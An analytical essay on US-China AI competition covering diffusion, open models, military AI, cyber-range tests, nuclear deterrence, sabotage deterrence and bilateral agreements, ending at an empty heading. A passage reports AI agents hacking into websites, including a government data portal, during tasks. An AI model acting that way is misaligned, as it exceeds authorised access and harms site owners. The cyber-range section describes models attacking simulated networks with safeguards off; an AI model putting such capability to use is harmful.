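Ding's theory assumes that spreading a technology takes a lot of human effort to train staff, adapt software and reorganise work. AI agents could do part of this themselves. For example, an agent might write the program that connects it to a hospital's records, and even digitise the paper ones.

In the earlier example, the country with better models saved only 3 percent because it used them for a tenth of its work. If those models could largely install themselves, and the country therefore used them for 40 percent of its work, it would save 12 percent, more than its rival's 8 percent. Inventing better models would then matter more because it would also lead to wide use.

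Ding accepts that AI could be different from earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. But in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. Their main job became setting up and supervising agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. Ding argues that if three specialists at a leading AI company had to change how they worked this much, a whole economy will need a long time to adapt.

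In a reply to the post, a reader made the serious objection that Ding had hardly considered how much AI might improve in a short time. Better models may need less supervision than the ones in OpenAI's experiment, and Ding's joke that artificial general intelligence is always two years away looks weaker after the rapid progress of 2026. AI is also reaching companies far faster than electricity did, although the NBER survey shows that a company can adopt it without changing much.

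Physical work is harder to speed up. Chen gives the example of Tesla, which has very advanced self-driving software but still needed years of factory work and supplier development to mass-produce cars. An AI agent can redesign a production line in an afternoon, but someone still has to buy and install the machines. Hospitals and banks also have to satisfy regulators, however capable the software is.

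Advanced AI would therefore weaken Ding's claim most for work that people do on computers. There, the main limit on use might become the number of AI agents a country can run at once. That would favour the United States, which Dan Wang estimates in The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Ding's theory would still fit factories and building sites fairly well. Wang thinks China's efforts to integrate AI throughout its economy are better coordinated than those of the United States.

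### Complete American systems and free Chinese models

The second kind of advantage comes from use by other countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting the full American AI "stack": chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages of all these, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans and diplomacy. A foreign health ministry could then buy a complete system from one American group. An analysis on Fudan University's website describes this as part of a shift from restricting China's access to technology towards competing for dominance over the world's AI ecosystem.

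China relies more on models that people can download for free. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, Xi committed to open source, though ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questions whether the commitment will last. China also works through BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. In 2024 Xi announced a China-BRICS centre for AI development and cooperation. Such a centre can offer training and contacts, but governments can download Chinese models without joining any group.

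Some Chinese scholars openly want China to gain market share abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with officials, recommends a "land-grabbing" approach to countries that belong to neither side. China would win their markets as cheaply as possible and accept losses if necessary. His proposal isn't government policy.

China is much better placed to supply the world with models than with the chips to run them. Its chipmakers are expanding fast and supplied nearly 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, but Chan says China's factories still struggle to make enough advanced chips.

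The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Kritik Bakis says that a country gains more from getting its systems adopted abroad before its rivals do if those rivals can easily catch up at the frontier. But users can also easily replace a model that rivals can match, so market share in models may be worth least when countries compete hardest for it.

### Adoption and the cost of switching

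For a country to gain an advantage from market share abroad, foreign users must first choose its technology, and many have chosen Chinese models. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants of them, according to The Cipher Brief. The American company Airbnb uses Qwen heavily in its customer service.

Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (2026), a Korean article, reports that Chinese models handled about 69 percent of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's 50 most popular models in late October 2026. American models still earned more money. OpenRouter isn't typical of the market, because it attracts developers who want to compare prices and change models often, and its figures leave out direct use of ChatGPT.

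The next step in the argument is that users become dependent because switching is hard. OpenRouter's rankings are evidence against this, at least for models. The most popular model in May was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which led QOSHE's *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) to call it the most widely used AI in the world. By mid-October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had taken its place. If developers could switch away from Kimi within five months, they can presumably switch away from DeepSeek too.

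Other layers of the stack are harder to replace.

| What a country uses | What switching requires | What the supplier can cut off |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model | New settings, tests and perhaps prompts | All access, immediately |
| An open-weight model on its own machines | Another download and new tests | Future versions only |
| A cloud service | Moving data and rewriting software | All access, immediately |
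| Chips in its own data centre | New hardware and software to match | New chips, spare parts and updates |

Users can also make a model harder to replace by training it further on private data or building many tools around its particular behavior. But that difficulty comes from the users' own work, and there is no fee to keep using an open-weight model.

Customers find it harder to switch chips than models, because developers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and have to adapt it for other hardware. The American export programme therefore has the best chance of creating lasting customers when it sells chips and cloud services, and the worst when it sells models. Huawei is trying to make switching easier by making its newer chips more compatible with CUDA.

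Buyers can also replace parts of a package. Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese stack fanciful, and notes that the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a bank in Kenya ran Qwen on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, a Chinese model would gain a user, but American companies would get most of the money.

### Revenue, standards and leverage

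Supporters of gaining market share abroad expect it to bring income, influence over technical standards and political leverage. Income is the most straightforward of these, and American companies earn more of it than Chinese ones because they charge for their closed models. Chinese companies give models away for commercial reasons. According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba wanted to attract customers to its cloud service and DeepSeek to attract researchers.

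Free models can also hurt a rival that depends on sales. American companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centres, chips and computing power this year, according to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), and need to earn enough from that investment to fund further advances. If free Chinese models force American prices down, China may gain even when its companies earn nothing. American open-weight models would also push prices down, but Chan wants Washington to encourage them because developers who want a free model now often choose a Chinese one.

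The claim about standards is weaker. OhmyNews argues that the most widely used model will set the standard, as Windows and Android did. But people stayed with Windows because thousands of programs ran only on it. Android is free, and Google gets much of its control over it from the app store and other services it doesn't give away. A foreign company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no similar tie to the model or its developer.

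Setting a standard may bring little control. Many AI companies, including DeepSeek, let developers send requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. This informal standard gave OpenAI influence over how the industry works, but it also makes it easier for OpenAI's customers to switch to competitors. Standards for chips and data centres could give more advantage to whoever sets them, since hardware is expensive to replace.

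Open weights also limit China's influence over content, because users can retrain the models. Perplexity, for example, retrained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship before offering it to customers. China could still gain some influence over what people read when users leave a model's political omissions in place.

China can't withdraw a model that a foreign government has already downloaded, so its leverage would come from threatening to stop releasing new ones. Chinese authorities have reportedly talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access (Hsu, 2026, *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*). If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a year-old model will be far less capable than a new one. Withholding new models could then hurt foreign users, but only if nobody else offered a good replacement.

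American suppliers can do more damage, as foreign customers saw in 2026. On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable both for everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Within days the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and keep.

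The order showed that Washington can cut off American AI around the world almost at once, which gave every foreign customer a reason to keep a replacement ready. A government can use American models for most of its work and store a Chinese one on its own computers at little cost. If a dispute with Washington cut off the American models, the government could switch to the Chinese one and keep working, with some loss of quality. Chips would be much harder to replace, so market share in chips is the kind most likely to give the United States lasting leverage.

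## Military superiority and how China could respond

A military definition of AI supremacy has to specify what better AI would let American forces do to Chinese forces, or stop Chinese forces from doing. The possibilities vary widely in ambition. The United States might sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait while losing fewer ships and pilots. It might blind Chinese commanders in the first hours of a war by breaking into their networks. At the extreme, it might find and destroy China's nuclear missiles before China could launch them.

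The Pentagon's current AI strategy, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), doesn't choose among these aims. It calls for "Military AI Dominance" and an "AI-first" force, but its public text refers only to adversaries, without naming China. The classified annexes may be more specific.

### From a model to a battlefield effect

The armed forces can't use a model in combat until they have installed it on classified networks and connected it to their data, sensors and weapons. Officers then have to learn when to trust it, and units have to change how they fight. The forces also need enough missiles, drones and ships to act on what the AI finds. A delay in any of these can use up a lead in AI.

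The Pentagon's strategy is strongest on the early steps. It tells officials to get the latest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't set by law, and an office that refuses to share data has seven days to justify its refusal. If the best public Chinese models are about three months behind, American forces would have a better model for roughly two months before China's developers matched it, plus however long China's military took to install its own. A 30-day delay would be a big improvement on the nine-month delay in the example about Buchanan's fears.

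The later steps take longer than two months. The strategy requires each service chief and combatant commander to appoint someone to develop tactics alongside the technology, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. But most of the metrics it requires, such as deployment speed and usage, would show only that troops have AI and use it. It also calls for metrics of "mission impact" but does not specify what they should include.

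The strategy says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. Accepting that risk is reasonable for software that drafts supply orders, but much less so for software that recommends targets, because some faults may appear only in a war, when the enemy is feeding the system misleading data.

### Intelligence, autonomous weapons and command

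AI can help intelligence analysts search far more satellite images, radio signals and sonar recordings than people could alone. China wants the same ability. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to detect American naval forces on and under the sea. Most of the projects were small and had to be finished within months, and the collection excludes classified work, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

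Better sensors on both sides might not favour the side with the better AI. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to bring large ships and aircraft across an ocean, while China could fire missiles from trucks on its own territory. If AI made everything easier to find, American forces could lose more from being found than they gained from finding Chinese launchers.

With autonomous weapons, numbers matter as well as software. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones have caused about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. People steered most of those drones, so the figure is better evidence of what cheap drones can do than of what AI can do. Autonomy would let drones keep attacking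 when the enemy jams the radio link, and would let one person direct many aircraft. Probasco and colleagues found a Chinese request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In a long war, China's capacity to manufacture drones could outweigh a modest American lead in the models that fly them.

AI could help officers choose among plans and pass orders faster. The PLA hopes it will also make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports that some PLA researchers want junior commanders to make more decisions themselves, which would be faster, but the Communist Party prefers central control. If the Party uses AI to centralise command further, Chinese units may be slow to react once they lose contact with headquarters.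 American attacks on headquarters will achieve less if it delegates. The benefit to the United States of having better AI for command therefore depends partly on whether China delegates, which it hasn't decided.

An AI-first military also gives its enemy new targets. Chinese doctrine calls for paralysing an opponent by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, and American forces that rely on AI will depend on all of these. China's military press has nevertheless treated American use of AI as a reason to hurry. Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that the newspaper PLA Daily called the war against Iran the first in which AI was part of the whole cycle of operations, from intelligence to damage assessment. The PLA's timetable for its most ambitious goal is far longer than any plausible lead in AI models. According to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on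 Artificial Intelligence* by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), that goal is to match or exceed American military capabilities by mid-century.

### The British hacking tests

The best public evidence of rising military capability comes from cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's easier ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

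The Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive research. The models had to obtain the data protecting an administrator's password in the research section. Nobody had planted a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

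The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, which are meant to stop the public from using them for attacks.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
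- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details.

The network was also small, with no real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or avoid a capable security team. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of those rated "Elite" (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

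Even so, a thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000, so a government could afford to attack a great many networks at once without finding thousands of skilled hackers. The tests don't show that the model could switch off China's air defences on a chosen night. To do that, an attacker must get into a network that may have no connection to the internet, stay hidden for months, and be confident that the attack will work at the right moment.

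A lead in hacking may not last long either. Chinese open-weight models have been only months behind, though AISI cautioned earlier in the year that past lags don't predict whether such models will match the most recent advances. American hospitals, power companies and military suppliers run much the same software as everyone else. Unless they fix its flaws in those months, the United States may end up more vulnerable to attack than it was before its own companies made the breakthrough.

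### Kissinger's question

American strategists have argued before about what superiority is for. In July 1974, after arms talks in Moscow, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and "What do you do with it?" He meant nuclear superiority. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough warheads to destroy the other after absorbing an attack, so a few thousand more would protect neither.

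The usual reply is that superiority affects bargaining even if nobody fires a missile. The side that would suffer more in a war may back down first, even if both would suffer terribly. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the country with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way in nuclear crises. Kissinger also came to regret his remark, which he blamed on exhaustion and exasperation.

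The historical evidence is thin, however. There have been few nuclear crises, and the side with more warheads often had other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it also had a much stronger navy in the Caribbean. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied a larger set of military threats and found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing opponents to give something up.

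AI superiority could be more useful than extra warheads because it might help in non-nuclear wars. If China's leaders thought American forces could quickly defeat an invasion of Taiwan, they would have less reason to attempt one. But an advantage helps in bargaining only if the opponent believes it exists, and some of the most valuable AI capabilities, unlike missiles, are hard to display without making them useless. For example, if the United States demonstrated a secret way into a Chinese command network, China would close it.

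### How sure a leader would have to be

The most dangerous use of AI superiority would be against China's nuclear deterrent, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI might help American forces track mobile missile launchers and submarines by combining data from many sensors, disrupt China's orders to fire, and shoot down any missiles it still launched. Partial success would not be enough, because a single missile that got through could destroy a city.

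Suppose China has 100 launchers and the United States has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 100, the United States would need a 99.99 percent chance against each launcher. Real failures also come in groups, since losing track of one submarine would mean missing every missile on board.

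A leader would have to weigh that probability against what is at stake. If a successful strike brings a gain G, and retaliation after a failed one brings a loss L, then striking beats doing nothing only if the probability of complete success, p, satisfies

p > L / (L + G)

If losing several American cities would be 100 times as bad as disarming China would be good, an attack to disarm China would need more than a 99 percent chance of success to be worth the risk. A leader could hardly know that the chance was so high, because nobody can test such an attack in advance and China can change where it hides its missiles.

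In a crisis, the leader may believe that waiting will also bring a loss, W. The condition then becomes p > (L − W) / (L + G). When W is half of L, the required probability falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent. An imperfect capability that nobody would use in peacetime could therefore become tempting if both sides thought war was coming.

China has reason to take precautions even if it thinks an American strike has less than a 99 percent chance of success. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese analysts already see US decisions to add AI to its nuclear command systems as a threat to China's ability to retaliate, and expect China to respond with nuclear forces that are more mobile and better at getting through defences. This is bad for the United States because an advantage too uncertain to use could still alarm China into building more weapons.

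### What China could do if it felt itself falling behind

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the second also arms and both end up worse off. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well. The owner of a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair their own systems or break into someone else's, and foreign governments can't tell which the owner intends by looking at the data centre.

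If China's leaders believed that American supremacy was near, they could try to match it by building an equally good model or by stealing a frontier model's weights, which would be faster. More missiles, decoys and drones, or wired links that no one can hack remotely, might also cancel a particular American advantage at lower cost than building a model.

China could try to protect its weapons and research by hiding them. It could move its missile launchers more often, and its companies could stop publishing their best models. Withholding models would also make American estimates of the AI gap between the two countries less reliable. Officials in Washington might then assume the worst and speed up AI development, even if China's hidden models were unremarkable.

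China could try to slow American AI development through sabotage. Spies could corrupt a training run, and hackers could damage a data centre's power supply or cooling. Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed how vulnerable data centres are to missiles and drones, although attacking one inside the United States would be far more serious.

China could also threaten Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. American companies could keep using the chips they already own during a blockade, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If new supply stopped completely, capacity after one year would be about 30 percent of what it would otherwise have been. China would suffer from the loss of trade and might end up at war. But export controls have already cut China off from many of the best chips made in Taiwan, so it would lose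 less of its frontier AI than the United States would.

In role-playing simulations of an AI race, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI (Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025)). This shows that people asked to think like a losing government consider force without much prompting, but not how likely a real government would be to use it, because players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war.

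### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of sabotage to keep the peace. No country would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

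The proposed responses escalate from spying to covert interference, then to open cyberattacks on data centres and finally to bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this sequence clear in advance, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think something like this deterrence already exists, because the big powers can damage one another's AI projects. The proposal is notable partly because Schmidt had described AI in 2020 as a race America must win.

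Critics, among them the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage the leader in AI before a breakthrough, when outsiders may not know how close the leader is. There is also no agreed line between ordinary commercial progress and a bid for domination, and every large American AI company is trying to build a much better model next year.

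Successful sabotage may not achieve much. Chinese public models are about three months behind, so an attack that delayed American developers by three months would only bring the two countries level. The Americans would keep their methods and staff, and would put their next data centre in a better-protected place. Covert sabotage is also the hardest kind to combine with deterrence, because the attacker has to make the threat known while keeping the means of carrying it out secret.

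Defenders can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, since even a moderate chance that a rival would wreck a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars might make a government hold back. That risk may stop a country from openly declaring that it intends to dominate the world through AI. It is much less likely to stop gradual progress by private companies, in which no single model looks worth risking a war over.

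RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model a contest between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This result is more pessimistic than the proposal by Hendrycks and his colleagues, in which the threat of sabotage keeps countries from provoking it. The danger increases when the paper adds the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" that artificial general intelligence might make possible. The outcome follows from the payoffs the model assumes, so it is a warning about what could happen and not an estimate of how likely it is.

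How long the uncertainty lasts also matters. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when neither side knows who is close. She suggests that faster development could improve stability by shortening this period. But it would also leave governments less time to check an alarming report before acting on it. Frelinger and Mueller's alternative is to make countries better able to withstand a rival's temporary lead. This would help whether or not the report is true, because a government that expects to survive a temporary disadvantage has less reason to attack.

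Washington could also try to reassure China directly. In October 2025, RAND recommended that the two countries declare that they accept each other's nuclear deterrent. It also recommended that the United States explicitly reject absolute versions of victory. Those steps would be difficult to reconcile with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. Chinese planners would also want evidence, such as limits on US efforts to track their submarines, because Washington could easily break a promise.

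### The agreements between Trump and Xi

The Council on Foreign Relations judged that, after their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two governments appeared to be setting AI and military technology aside while they bargained over less sensitive trade. But at a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The promise of human involvement in military decisions followed in Shenzhen on 19 November.

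| Agreement | Month in 2026 | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | September | What counts as an incident, and who answers at each end |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September | Whether either side must disclose or change anything |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | September | How it would apply to AI |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November | Which decisions it covers, what involvement means, and how anyone would check |

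Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue before the Shenzhen meeting as a chance to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. VOA noted that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. Kyle Chan told AFP that an arms control-style treaty limiting AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

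The promise about military decisions has at least two possible meanings. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone picks a target, while the second might only require a person to approve the operation, after which thousands of drones could choose targets on their own. China's official account was vaguer. The passage that Rediff (2026) quoted mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

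The broader promise would go against the direction both militaries are moving. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026) argues that once artificial general intelligence exists, any military that insists on keeping humans involved will lose. That may be true of a fight between drone swarms, where waiting a few seconds for approval could be fatal. It is a poor argument for removing humans from the decision to start a war, because a leader can usually spare an hour to decide. The narrower promise is therefore easier to keep, and it resembles the one Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise is easy to verify. For example, a software update could let a drone fire without the human permission it previously needed.

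The incident channel may be more useful, because AI agents can cause a crisis that nobody intended. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. This contradicts Bessent's claim, quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could use the channel to explain what happened and offer technical records. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had sabotaged the company on purpose would also call it an accident.

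## Whether the competition is a race

A government that thinks it is in a race has much more reason to sabotage a rival's data centre or skip a month of safety tests. A race needs a shared finish line, at least two competitors who want to reach it, and a prize for getting there first. Countries can compete hard without any of these. Germany and Japan, for example, have competed to sell cars for decades without either being expected to win.

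Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply a stricter test to AI. They define a country as racing to AGI only if the main aim of its frontier AI policy is to get there faster than anyone else. Such a country avoids anything that slows its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They also require a definite end point, and give GDP as an example of something countries don't race for, because an economy can always grow further.

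An arms race is a more specific idea, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that AI didn't fit this definition and that the two countries were in a technology competition. US spending still supports his view, since far more of it is private than military. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The comparison understates the military side, though, because the Pentagon uses models that this private money paid for.

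### Looking for the finish line

AGI is the usual candidate for the end point of the race. But models improve gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when AI becomes AGI, a problem raised in CFR's *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. A model might prove new theorems and still fail at something an office clerk finds easy. One government could then claim to have reached AGI while the other denied it. A decisive strategic advantage would be a clearer end point, since a country that can overrule every rival has plainly won, but its leaders might not know they had that advantage until they tried to use it.

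David Sacks defined winning differently when he was the White House's AI czar. Kahl and Mitre quote him in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* as saying that America wins if 80 percent of the world uses its technology. That share can at least be measured, but a country that reaches 80 percent can fall back to 60. Pursuing it can also conflict with the aim of reaching AGI first, as it does over chip sales to China.

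Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND count at least five races between the United States and China. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security agencies, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the technology that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the first and is in a weaker position in the others. The list is useful for seeing what the countries could compete over, but only the race to innovate has anything like a finish line, since the work of putting AI into factories and ministries goes on indefinitely.

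Kahl goes further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), where he says the most plausible result is an uneven division between two AI powers, with no clear winner. American companies would lead in the most advanced services, helped by their control of roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China would lead in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. This forecast fits the present evidence well, but it depends on these areas staying fairly separate, which they may not if AI agents can do much of the work of adoption.

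### What China is trying to do

Whether there is a race to AGI depends more on whether China's government is trying to get there first than on whether China and the United States need the same things from AI. Micah Musser wanted people to stop saying "race" because the two countries' needs differ, but countries can want the same technology for different reasons. A model that can work alone for days would be useful to both an American software company and a Chinese shipyard.

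Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the public evidence doesn't show that the competition is a race. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this judgement and largely share it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

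China's main plans suggest that it isn't racing to build AGI. The AI Plus policy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, as Transformer points out, and in the Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably need while good chips are scarce.

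China's treatment of American chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than any plan, because it made good chips harder for Chinese developers to get. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government made companies get approval before buying it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin cites remarks by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had so far sold none. A government racing to AGI would be unlikely to turn away good chips, but one preparing for a long contest might do so to protect its own chipmakers.

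Chinese companies' stated goals are closer to those of American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have expressed similar ambitions. The Chinese companies have much less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best American ones, so smaller budgets are weak evidence that Chinese companies are less ambitious.

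Some Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. People who share his view may see work on robots, which American analysts usually count as diffusion, as part of the pursuit of AGI.

Chinese leaders do use competitive language. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology while warning of unprecedented risks. An army has to keep holding high ground, so the phrase suggests a rivalry but not an end to it.

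All this evidence is public, and the published plans would look the same if there were a secret programme. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from official statements and how its rules change over time. Rendall and colleagues find it reassuring that AI development has not been as secretive as the nuclear arms race, but this became less reassuring in 2026, when Washington restricted foreign access to some models and Beijing reportedly considered doing the same.

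China is competing hard to stay near the frontier, but its government does not seem to have organised its AI policy around being first to AGI. The American government has not done so consistently either, or it would not have approved the H200 sales. The leading American companies fit the definition of a racer much better than either government does.

### Whether arriving first would matter

People who believe the competition is a race base much of their case on what the winner would gain. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that whoever first automates AI research will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months could be decisive at that stage. If he is right, China's present plans are little reassurance, because its companies are close enough to compete if its leaders change their minds, and he expected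 the Communist Party to start taking AGI seriously.

CFR questions what could happen in six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. The competition is a race only if some level, say 20, lets a country dominate another at level 19. It may instead take level 30 to dominate a country at level 15. In that case, a country that reached every level slightly early would gain no decisive advantage. They add that AI companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, which would make a 15-level gap hard to keep.

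Nobody has shown that winning an AI race would give a country control over its rivals, but a government doesn't need proof to take the possibility seriously. Even a 5 percent chance of falling under a rival's control would justify spending heavily on research and defence, though not taking every risk that might help a country win.

### Who gains from the race story

American technology companies have often cited competition with China when asking for money or fewer rules. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American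 companies behind Chinese ones. His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, warned that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage.

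Opponents of regulation also used the story. In 2024 California considered a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright limits on training data.

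Companies with different products disagree about how the US should win the race. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on chips, while Nvidia would like to sell to those developers and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The race may still be real. People can profit from a true claim, and some of those who profit from this one sincerely believe it. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 also gave Americans a reason to worry before most of this lobbying took place. The case against the companies comes largely from one group of researchers, since the Transformer article is based on a paper that the article's writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. But most of the advertisements, submissions and testimony are public. Officials would be wise to check a company's warnings about China as carefully as they check its claims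 about its own products.

### When fear of losing is enough

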